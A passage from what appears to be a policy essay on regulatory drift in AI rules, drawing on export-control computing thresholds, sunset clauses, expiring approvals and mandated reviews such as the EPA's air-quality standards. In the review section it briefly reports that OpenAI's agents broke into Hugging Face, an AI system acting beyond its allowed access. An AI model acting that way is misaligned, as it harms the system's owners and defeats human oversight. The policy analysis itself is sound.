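| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 to February 2000 are for civilian buyers in the countries of concern. Military buyers had a lower limit until the government merged the two limits in 2000.

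Delegation made updates fast. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling each year. The government usually justified the increases by saying that technology had advanced. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000), for example, cites "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Officials also argued that foreign companies sold similar machines, so a license requirement would reduce American firms' sales without keeping the computers from anyone.

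By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have required licenses for many home computers. Applications for machines that anyone could buy in a shop would have overwhelmed the licensing office.

But the danger didn't change with the market. *Export Controls* (2002), by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cites a 2001 report from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. That report concluded that a computer of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The limit announced the following January was 19 times that level, and computers at or below it could meet 98 percent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials told the GAO that the limit was chosen based on the market and on what the administration believed it could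 control. In effect, the administration had indexed the limit to what companies were selling, so it rose far past the level identified in the 2001 report, as the arithmetic predicts for a compute threshold tied to the frontier.

The evidence about the market was also poor. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. The administration then told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the ten in May 2002, only one was making such a server. Little business was at stake. In 2001 the government received 16 applications to export computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15 of them.

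The Commerce Department disputed GAO's findings and said its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that the main point still held, because a country could link many small computers to match a large one. If so, the controls had lost most of their force at any limit, and raising the limit sacrificed little protection. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked computers weren't comparable to a single powerful machine, so the government's own experts disagreed on this crucial question.

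Congress had tried to prevent this kind of loosening. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in a report covering foreign availability, all potential military uses, and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate, and GAO reached the same conclusion about the increases before and after it. The new limits took effect anyway. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any further change, but it later recorded that suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

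### A number that was easy to change and a unit that wasn't

The unit was harder to change than the threshold. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, and by 2001 GAO and two other expert bodies wanted to abandon it. The government kept using it until 2006. The president could raise the threshold tenfold with a report to Congress, but MTOPS was written into the law, and Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would take a change in the statute.

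The new formula improved on the old one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips did in bulk, which could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. It also didn't distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, specialized designs that mattered more for national security. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The government set the new limit at 0.75 weighted units, so a vector computer with a raw speed of 1 trillion operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a license, while an ordinary one with the same speed scores 0.3 and doesn't.

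Changing the unit also loosened the rule, because some computers above the old limit were below the new one and none moved the other way. The bureau expected about 90 percent fewer license applications, though this meant only six fewer over the next six months. Since 2002 it had approved 29 computer exports on condition that the buyers accept extensive restrictions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold...* (2006) reports that all but one of those computers would now need no license. The auditors could not work out why officials had picked 0.75 over the other limits they had considered, because nobody had written down how they reached the decision.

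If a legislature replaces training compute with a better measure of AI, the old and new limits will be in different units and hard to compare, so a relaxation could pass as a technical correction. The legislature could guard against this by using both measures for a while and publishing which models each would cover.

Officials who kept revising the limit still missed a related number. One clause exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress before certain sales to countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. The exemption covered nothing after the general limit passed that figure in 1998, but the Bureau of Industry and Security admits that it "repeatedly overlooked" the clause until 2006. This oversight did no harm, but an exemption that grew in importance as the technology changed might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

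The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) made another increase under the new formula to carry out an agreement among exporting countries.

### Loosening by patient count

A rule can also specify in advance how it will change. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

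The schedule avoids two problems from the export controls. Nobody has to lobby for the next relaxation, and everyone knows the terms before the first patient. But a count of patients measures experience, and good results are what should justify less supervision. Experience is easy to mistake for good results when the numbers are small. If the system made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a record of 100 patients with no serious mistakes is compatible with an error rate as high as about 3 percent. With 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent.

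The stages in this example depend only on the number of patients, not on the system's error rate. Physicians could report bad decisions, and the state could withdraw its permission, but someone would have to decide how many mistakes are too many after they had happened, with a company waiting to expand. The state could instead set the standard beforehand. It might allow the second stage only if physicians had overruled no more than two of the first 100 prescriptions, and return to full approval if they later overruled more than two in any 100.

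For acne creams, the simpler schedule is probably good enough, since a wrong choice seldom does lasting damage. It would be a poor model for riskier medicine, or for AI agents with access to sensitive systems, because supervision would loosen on schedule even if results were getting worse. The count would also need to restart after a major update to the model, since results from 500 patients treated by one version are weak evidence about the next. The weekly sample could also drift if physicians always check 20 cases, which is a fifth of the decisions when the system treats 100 patients a week but 1 percent when it treats 2,000.

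## Sunset clauses: rules that end unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. Indexing and delegation make a rule easier to update, while a sunset clause makes it riskier not to update it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that temporary ones end if the legislature does nothing.

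A sunset clause changes who has to get past the veto points. When the first US Congress debated whether its tax on imports should expire, some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry objected that the president or a single house could block the repeal. With an expiry date, supporters would need both houses and the president to renew the tax, and opponents could end it by blocking renewal at any one of those points. James Madison's proposal to include the date passed.

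Policy drift depends on an old rule staying in force when nobody acts. A sunset clause prevents this by ending the rule unless it is renewed, but it can do more damage than the drift would have, depending on what expires.

### What a deadlock leaves behind

Suppose a law requires AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and legislators can't agree on how to update it. Without a sunset clause, the old duty remains but gradually protects people less, whereas a sunset clause would end it on the expiry date. If the sunset clause instead applies only to an exemption for small developers, a deadlock ends the exemption, and small developers have to test too.

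| What expires | Deadlock without a sunset clause | Deadlock with one |
|---|---|---|
| A protection, such as a duty to test models | The duty continues and weakens | The duty ends |
| A permission, such as approval to sell a model | The approval continues even if the danger has grown | The developer must stop or reapply |
| An exemption, such as one for small developers | The exemption continues | The full duties apply |
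| A numerical line, such as 10²⁶ FLOP | The old number stays | The result depends on the fallback |

A compute threshold that expires needs a fallback, because a law that covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover nothing if the threshold lapsed without a replacement. The law could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP after two years unless legislators choose another figure. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the new threshold would be about right. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the new threshold would still be ten times too high.

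The invented rule from the start, whose protective force fell from 65 percent to 34 percent in three years, illustrates the risk of putting a sunset clause on a protection. Suppose legislators have a one-in-three chance of updating the rule and restoring its force to 65 percent. Without a sunset clause, the expected protective force is about 44 percent, because the old rule remains if they fail. With a sunset clause, the force is 65 percent if they succeed and zero if they fail. The clause therefore does better on average only if the deadline raises the chance of a successful update from 33 percent to more than 68 percent. If legislators renew the rule without updating it, they have risked losing it for no gain in protection.

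### What deadlines have produced

American states ran the largest experiment with sunset clauses. The first general state sunset law passed in 1976, and about half the states eventually had one. Supporters, including the citizens' group Common Cause, wanted legislators to review each agency periodically and close those that no longer served a purpose.

The evaluations that Gersen cites are mixed. A study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman argued that sunset review led legislators there to review agencies more. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, was disappointed by the results elsewhere because he thought states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. The reviews made a lot of work for agencies and legislative committees, and general sunset laws quickly fell out of favor. So the deadlines led to more review, at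 least in Tennessee, but there is little sign that the reviews changed much.

Congress never passed a general sunset law. A 1977 bill would have ended every federal program after five years unless Congress renewed it. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) reports that interest groups got tax breaks exempted from the bill, so the benefits with the best-organized defenders would have escaped review.

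Congress passed the assault weapons ban in 1994, prohibiting certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban partly defined these weapons by features such as a bayonet mount, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without the listed features. This looks like categorical freezing, though the ban still provided some protection. Supporters tried and failed to renew it in 2004. Gersen cites a New York Times report that attributed the failure to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. Because the ban had a sunset clause, opponents could end all of its remaining protection by blocking renewal, without having to pass a repeal.

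The 2001 tax cuts show how hard it can be to let a benefit expire. Congress gave them an end date largely because a temporary cut appears to cost less under its budget rules. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson predicted that the people who benefited, many of them wealthy, would press hard for an extension. Farrell (2010), in *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, was doubtful. He argued that supporters of the cuts now needed new legislation, so they might have done better with smaller cuts that had no end date. Five months later Congress renewed important parts of the cuts, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent. Taxes would have risen if Congress had not acted, but neither party wanted to be blamed for raising them on most households.

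### A surveillance power that expired

Congress has used sunset clauses to keep some control over surveillance. It set about half of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, to expire at the end of 2005. After intense debate and a short extension, it renewed most of them in March 2006.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies don't need a separate court order for each target, and they also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets. When Congress extended the power in 2024, it also wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the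 warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal may explain only part of the fall, because the FBI already had some of these rules.

In 2026 Congress couldn't agree on a long-term renewal of Section 702. Malay Mail (2026) reported another short extension on 30 April, and on 11 June the House rejected a further one. The surveillance power lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

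Surveillance continued anyway because a special court approves the program for up to a year at a time, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they run out. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need an order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). This would be a far stricter rule for a program that had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

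Supporters of the power now have to persuade Congress to restore it. In November, three senior officials wrote to Congress asking it to do so, while civil liberties groups demanded a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether to put a renewal in the annual defense bill. An executive order may also be a way to fill the gap without Congress. In June, two senior senators asked the administration to have one drafted "if necessary".

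Whether this counts as restoring a safer default depends on which harm a person is worried about. Someone worried about privacy will see Section 702 as a permission that should expire, while the officials see it as protection against attacks and warn that a delay in restoring it puts lives at risk.

### An exemption that works as a protection

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is even harder to classify. It shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It is an exemption in form, so letting it expire restores a stricter rule for companies. But its purpose is to help defenders learn about attacks, so its expiry could make the public less safe. Anyone drafting a sunset clause should therefore ask how expiry would affect the harm, whether the provision is labelled a rule or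 an exemption.

The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it through short-term funding bills, and as of early December 2026 it was due to expire again on 11 December. Industry groups want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is blocking it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The deadline gives him leverage because he minds a lapse less than the law's supporters do.

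It has also held up an update to the law. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, says the law would benefit from definitions covering newer dangers such as unauthorized distillation of a company's models. He wants Congress to renew the current text for a few years first, so legislators have time to revise it. Daniel hasn't seen much change in how existing members share information, but he thinks the uncertainty may have kept other organizations from starting to share. In this case the deadline led to a lapse and then a series of routine renewals, with very little re-examination.

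### Why scholars disagree about temporary laws

Gersen favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks, mainly because legislators will know more later. When they are likely to misjudge a new risk, a second decision lets them correct the mistake. People also tend to overestimate dangers that have just been in the news, and a temporary law lets Congress respond without committing itself for decades. Lobbyists who expect to return for a renewal also have a reason to be honest, since legislators can punish them for misleading claims.

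Kysar replies that better information doesn't help if legislators ignore it. Congress kept renewing a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. She also notes that Congress can correct a law that has no end date. It wrote a travel ban on foreigners with HIV into law in 1993 and removed the provision in 2008. But that correction took fifteen years, so the example may support Gersen's case more than hers.

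They also disagree about lobbying. Suppose an exemption saves a company $10 million a year, and the company values each year's savings at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent exemption is worth $100 million to it today, while a five-year exemption is worth about $41 million. The company should therefore be willing to spend less on lobbying for the shorter one, as Gersen argues. But if it expects to win every renewal, the later terms are worth the remaining $59 million, and it may spend just as much in total. Kysar worries that legislators like these deadlines because they can collect campaign contributions at each one. Frequent contact can also make legislators dependent on the lobbyists who are supposed to inform them.

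A temporary law can take more or less work to maintain than a permanent one. Gersen points out that it takes more work in the year of its renewal but may take less to defend in between, since opponents can wait for it to expire. But a legislature with many expiring laws will have less time for each. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs.

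Expiry can also distort the evidence that legislators later use. A company that expects a costly safety duty to end in two years may spend as little as possible on it. The duty then seems to achieve little, and legislators may let it expire when they should have kept it. By contrast, people rush to use a temporary benefit before it ends, which makes it look more effective than it would be in the long run. Gersen and Kysar both accept this point. It is a strong reason not to put a short sunset clause on a requirement to build expensive safeguards, such as better security for model weights.

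Temporary rules create uncertainty, but the legal scholar Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some gradual or temporary uncertainty may be needed for laws to keep up with society. In other work, Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules, with systematic testing and review, when regulators can't make informed predictions about a new product. She also suggests "sunrise clauses", which set out safety requirements in advance so that innovators have time to adjust. This also gives opponents time to contest the requirements. The EU, for example, postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems before they took effect.

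Kysar and Gersen's disagreement is narrower for AI than for taxes, because Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, which are close to the cases where Gersen favors them. But Kysar also warns that people can underreact to a risk, especially when the evidence is mixed and they accept only the parts that fit their views. This matters for AI because legislators have to act on many of the worst risks before any catastrophe. A temporary protection passed after a frightening incident could come up for renewal in a quiet year, when legislators may take the lack of harm as proof that the protection is unnecessary.

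### Expiry dates in AI rules

Utah gave one of the first American AI laws a sunset clause. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators re-examined the law and, in the same session, extended it to July 2027 and weakened its protection by narrowing the disclosure duty.

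In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation. The House version would have expired after ten years. This sunset applied to an exemption, so companies would have faced state rules again if Congress did nothing. But ten years is so long that the expiry date would have offered little protection against systems likely to appear before then.

Some AI permissions already have shorter terms. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes regulatory sandboxes, which waive or modify rules for a limited number of companies for a limited time. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits certain real-world tests of high-risk systems to six months, with one possible six-month extension. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the developer needs a new assessment to extend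 it. These certificates don't cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Company safety commitments can expire too. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait then ends even if staff haven't finished examining the model, unless the company extends it.

### An approval that expires while the rule stays

A legislature could get much of the benefit of a sunset clause without risking the protection by making approvals expire instead of the law. Suppose a permanent law bars developers from selling access to a highly capable model, or using one widely inside the company, without a current approval. Each approval ends after six months unless it is renewed. To renew it, the developer has to repeat the capability tests with the best methods then available, attack its own safeguards with current techniques, and report any serious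 incidents.

Say a regulator approves a model in January because its filters stop 95 percent of attacks by a skilled outside team. By June, they stop only 80 percent of attacks by a similar team with newer tools. A one-time approval would leave the model on sale, but if the approval lasts only until July, the developer has to improve the filters before then or withdraw the model. This deadline puts pressure on the right party, because the developer has the most to lose from a lapse and the best access to the evidence. The sunset clause in the assault weapons ban instead put pressure on the people who wanted the protection, who had to win again to keep it.

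The hardest question is what to do when the regulator misses the deadline for a renewal decision. If approvals continue until it decides, an understaffed agency will let them continue indefinitely, and the rule will drift again. Ending them at once avoids this, but a backlog could then shut down a safe model that hospitals depend on. One compromise is a single short extension, after which the developer could offer only a restricted version, such as one without tools that let the model act on its own. Section 702 shows why an extension needs a firm limit. Congress let that surveillance power expire in June, but the surveillance could continue for another nine months under approvals already in force.

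Renewal could also become routine. The more people rely on a model, the harder it is for a regulator to refuse renewal, much as Congress found it hard to end the tax cuts. Because developers replace their models often, customers may already be moving to a newer one when an approval runs out, which makes refusal easier. But the move doesn't help if the newer model has the same weakness, so the regulator would have to examine both.

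Expiry does almost nothing for open-weight models because people can keep using downloaded copies after an approval ends. The first approval decision therefore has to be right. Expiry also doesn't update the definition of a "highly capable" model, so a dangerous system below an outdated threshold would never need approval.

### How short the term would have to be

The right term depends on how much safety margin a model has when the regulator approves it and how fast attackers use it up. Suppose an attack on the model's safeguards costs *m* times the minimum that the regulator accepts, and the cost of such attacks halves every *h* months. The margin is gone after

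*T* = *h* × log₂(*m*)

months. Nobody has a good estimate of *h* for this purpose, but other measures of AI progress give a rough idea of the range.

| Time for the cost to halve | Where the rate comes from | A twofold margin lasts | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Slow end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress | 12 months | 40 months |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's doubling time for the tasks closed models can complete | 5.5 months | 18 months |
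| 3.6 months | Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 1.9 months | Cost of breaking into Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.9 months | 6 months |

The last rate comes from only two models, and none of the four rates directly measures attacks on a model's own safeguards. Developers also improve their safeguards after release, which would make the margin last longer. Still, the figures suggest a term of six to twelve months for a model with a tenfold margin, and a shorter term for one that barely passed. A four-year certificate would be much too long for a model whose main danger is that it helps people hack, though it may suit a hiring tool that changes little.

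The term can't be much shorter than the time a serious review takes. METR published its review of Anthropic's second Risk Report almost four months after the report's cutoff date. With a three-month term, the next approval would be due before reviewers had finished the last one, and they would probably start approving models without looking closely.

A legislature can't work at this pace. If it put a six-month sunset clause on the law itself, it would have to renew the law ten times in five years. Even if each vote independently had a 90 percent chance of success, the law would have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting that long without a lapse.

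## Mandated review: who must look again, when, and with what consequence

Approvals that expire keep pressure on developers, but the rule behind the approvals can still fall out of date, so someone has to re-examine the rule itself. A mandated review is a duty to do this at set times or after set events. The rule stays in force meanwhile, so a deadlock doesn't end the protection, as it can with an expiry date. But the review may also change nothing. Whether it counters drift depends on five choices:

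- what starts the review (a date, an event or both)
- who conducts it
- what evidence the reviewers can demand
- whether they must act on what they find
- what follows if nobody does the review

A poor choice on any of these can undo good choices on the rest. A punctual, independent reviewer may have little to say without access to a company's test results. Even with full access, a reviewer may be ignored if they can only write a report.

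### Five years on paper

The best-documented case is the review of American air quality standards. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants in outdoor air, including lead, ozone and fine particles. Since 1977, the act has required EPA to review each limit at least every five years and revise it as appropriate.

EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency's Process* (2024) describes the steps. Staff assess the latest research, estimate people's exposure and risk where the evidence supports it, and set out options. A committee of seven outside experts comments on the drafts and advises on whether to change the limit. The head of EPA then decides, and by law the decision must aim to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Anyone can sue EPA for missing the deadline.

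The design is strong on paper, but EPA has rarely kept to the schedule. Yeatman (2014), in *Deadline Citizen Suits*, counted 200 duties that EPA completed between 1993 and 2013 under three Clean Air Act programs, including the air quality reviews. EPA was late on 196 of them, by an average of 2,072 days (more than five and a half years). Yeatman, who worked for a free-market think tank, mainly blames the workload. All 50 states must submit plans for meeting a revised limit, and EPA must check each one, so six reviews can create 300 further deadlines.

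Lawsuits have forced some reviews. EPA set its limit for lead in 1978, at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and still hadn't completed a review when an environmental group sued in 2004. EPA admitted the violation and argued only about how much time it needed. In *Missouri Coalition for the Environment v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that EPA had "blatantly disregarded" the five-year mandate. EPA wanted until June 2009, but the judge gave it until September 2008 and set separate deadlines for the main drafts so that it couldn't leave everything to the end.

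After a short extension, EPA cut the limit by 90 percent in October 2008. The old limit had little effect by then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*, only two small areas still exceeded it, largely because unleaded gasoline had removed the main source of lead. Meanwhile, researchers had found that lead harmed children's learning at much lower levels. At least 17 counties violated the new limit, and probably more did, since fewer than 3 percent of counties had a working lead monitor.

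The court could require EPA to review the limit but not to change it. EPA set a new limit because the evidence was strong and the head of the agency accepted the outside experts' advice. The new limit came almost four and a half years after the lawsuit, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026.

### When nobody wants the review

Reviews often leave the limit unchanged. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm update, lists the status of all six pollutants as of April 2026. EPA's latest review had retained the existing limit for five of them. The carbon monoxide limit dates from 1971, and three reviews have retained it. Keeping a limit can be the right decision if the evidence hasn't changed, so these results don't show that the reviews failed.

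A right to sue over a missed review is useful only when someone who can sue expects the review to help. The next reviews of those five pollutants were all overdue, yet nobody had sued to force them. Jenner & Block explains that environmental groups, which usually bring these cases, feared what the current administration would decide. EPA had stopped defending its own 2024 limit on fine particles and was asking a court to strike it down. By March 2026 it had also selected six members for a reconstituted expert committee, largely from industry and state environmental offices, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Implementation of 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* (2026).

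A punctual review can also be a poor one. In 2018 EPA's leaders decided to take the five-year deadline seriously and hurried through reviews of the limits on ozone and fine particles. They stopped using extra panels of outside scientists, citing the need to finish on time. Critics suspected that the real aim was to finish before the president's term ended (Reilly 2020, *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*). EPA kept both limits unchanged in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act Issues in the 117th Congress* notes concerns that the faster procedure had compromised the review of the latest science. The next administration reopened both decisions within a year and tightened the fine-particle limit in 2024.

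Even with this record, air quality is among the programs that agencies have built most successfully into their normal work, according to Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). They found at least 40 American statutes that call for periodic reviews. Agency staff told them that reviews are more likely to happen when the statute sets a definite interval than when it just says "periodically".

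### A duty to look and no duty to change

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 has a much weaker review clause. Section 610 requires federal agencies to re-examine, within ten years, any rule with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses. The agency has to consider whether to keep, amend or repeal the rule, but it doesn't have to revise anything. The act doesn't define the quoted phrase, and each agency decides which of its rules meet it.

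Agencies used this freedom to avoid most of the work. Some set a very high bar for "significant". Others argued that the burden came from the underlying statute, not their rule, or asked whether amending a rule would restart the ten-year clock. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* estimated from agencies' published plans for 2004 that they were reviewing fewer than 10 percent of the rules that affected small entities. When the official responsible for monitoring the act wrote to at least 83 agencies in 1992, only 13 of the 55 that replied had published the review plan the law required, and the official had no power to compel the others.

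The agencies disagreed about which rules to review, and their disagreement bears directly on drift. EPA thought it had to review only rules that had a significant impact when it issued them. The Department of Transportation pointed out that a rule's impact can change dramatically in ten years, so it re-examined all of its rules. Under EPA's reading, reviews would miss every rule that had become burdensome since its adoption, which is the kind they are most needed to find.

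The act has no penalties. Since 1996 small businesses have been able to challenge an agency's Section 610 decisions in court, but the American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* found no such challenge. GAO found that voluntary reviews led to changes more often than mandatory ones. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already want to change, so this doesn't prove that voluntary reviews are better.

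### How the AI reviews compare

| Review | What starts it | Who conducts it | Evidence | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: lists of banned and high-risk uses | Every year | European Commission | Member states must supply information | Propose changes if necessary |
| EU AI Act: the whole law | August 2029, then every four years | European Commission | The same | Propose changes if necessary |
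| SB 53: legal definitions | Every year from January 2027 | California's Department of Technology | Research, existing standards, public input | Recommend changes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least once a year | OpenAI | Its own data | None to revise |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months, with earlier analyses of some models | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Its own data | Explain whether benefits justify the risks |

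The EU dates come from Article 112 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The yearly review covers the lists of uses, such as hiring tools, but not the compute threshold for general-purpose models, which loses force fastest. The Commission has a separate power to change that threshold, but no set date for doing so. The first scheduled evaluation of the whole law comes five years after it entered into force. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 100,000-fold at Epoch AI's best guess and 32-fold at the low end of its range.

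California's review is more frequent and rightly examines the definitions that determine who has duties. But it only produces advice, which the legislature can ignore, and the department must judge from outside how much compute developers use and what their models can do.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their own frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate". The Clean Air Act uses almost the same words, but applies them to a limit that must protect public health, so a court can judge whether EPA's decision does that. SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a framework must reach, so a court has very little to judge an update against.

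OpenAI had made a similar promise before the law took effect. Its April 2025 framework calls for a review at least once a year to check that the framework is still sufficient. The first was due by mid-April 2026, about three months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may well have done the review without announcing it, since the clause doesn't require publication. If so, the review left most safeguards tied to release. OpenAI finally rewrote the framework in response to a serious accident and the arrival of models with critical hacking abilities.

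Anthropic's reviews are the most frequent and detailed. Each Risk Report must cover the models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. In it, Anthropic must state whether it believes the models have crossed any thresholds, and disclose missed safety goals and noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous report. It must also publicly reassess whether its decisions to use risky models internally between reports still seem reasonable, which few rules of any kind require of the people who write them.

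But these reports examine the models and safeguards, and they aren't required to assess whether the thresholds are still in the right place. Anthropic promises to keep updating its policy as it learns more, but sets no fixed date. About once a year, it also commissions an outside audit of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The audit covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore catch a late report, but would have no reason to object to one that was on time and relied on a test that harmless models had begun to pass.

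### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024, looking back on the first year, Anthropic disclosed that its most recent tests had finished three days late. Staff had used the extra time to draw out more of the model's capabilities, which improved the tests. The delay prompted the company to extend the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

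A three-day delay is trivial compared with EPA's five and a half years, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. Anthropic also had a sound reason for wanting more time, as EPA's hurried reviews in 2020 suggest. But doubling the interval was a large response to a delay of about 3 percent. At the pace Mozilla estimates, the length of task that closed models can complete grows by about 46 percent in three months and 113 percent in six.

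A review on a fixed schedule is always somewhat out of date. Just before the next one comes out, its evidence is as old as the interval between reviews plus the time it took to publish, which for Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months plus 30 days. In seven months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold. An outside review, such as METR's, adds further delay.

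More frequent reviews would reduce the lag but cost more and leave less time for each. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and less frequent where each review is expensive. They also found that statutes typically set an interval without a stated reason. *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests a more flexible arrangement in which an agency can use each review to set the date of the next. An AI regulator could wait another year after a year of little change, but only three months after a large jump in capability.

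### What an event trigger would have to measure

An event can also trigger a review. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. Its 30-day deadline for analyzing riskier internal models works similarly.

Both triggers depend on the company's judgment. The release trigger is also weak because an analysis in a system card counts as an earlier public analysis, so a brief discussion in each card resets the comparison for the next release. A series of modest releases could then add up to a large gain without triggering an extra analysis, as weekly changes to an internal model can. The regular Risk Report should catch this, which is a good reason to keep a fixed date for it.

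SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe "any criteria" that trigger updates. A company could satisfy this with a criterion as vague as "significant new information". To counter drift, the criteria would have to trigger an update when one of the four parts of protective force falls.

| Part of the rule | An event that could start a review |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Ten models outside the rule match the best covered model of two years ago |
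| Trigger | Most models that experts consider harmless pass the capability test |
| Safeguard | A skilled outside team can defeat it for half what it cost at the last review |
| Enforcement | Each human reviewer has twice as many decisions to check as at the last review |

The numbers are only illustrations, but someone other than the company should be able to observe the event that triggers a review, or at least check the company's figures. The coverage trigger would be the easiest to check, because outsiders can test public models. Checking the enforcement trigger would require access to internal records, and a company could delay a review by counting decisions differently.

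An incident is easier to recognize than any of these, but it comes late. The Hugging Face breach revealed a gap in OpenAI's rules only after the agents had got through it. Near misses would give earlier warning if companies had to report them, but SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves many of them out.

### More chances to weaken a rule

Every review is also an opportunity to loosen the rule. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of loosening it in a way that no later review reverses. Ten reviews in five years would then carry about a 65 percent risk of at least one such loosening, compared with 10 percent for a single review. This pattern may well fit a company that reviews its own rule under competitive pressure better than it fits an independent agency.

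Anthropic's record partly supports the objection. The company rewrote its threshold for automated AI research four times in less than two years, and several of the changes made it harder to meet. The environmental groups that decided not to sue EPA seem to share the worry, since they apparently prefer an overdue review to one by officials they distrust.

Over the longer history of air quality regulation, however, when EPA changed a limit after a review, as with lead in 2008, ozone in 2015 and particles in 2024, it usually tightened it. *Modernizing Air Regulation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank where Yeatman worked, complains that the five-year review duty has in practice made standards ever stricter, which is an overstatement because many reviews changed nothing. The law required EPA to protect health, and new research tended to find harm at lower levels. The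 reviewers of AI frameworks mostly work for the developers and have no comparable legal standard to meet, so more frequent reviews are riskier for those frameworks.

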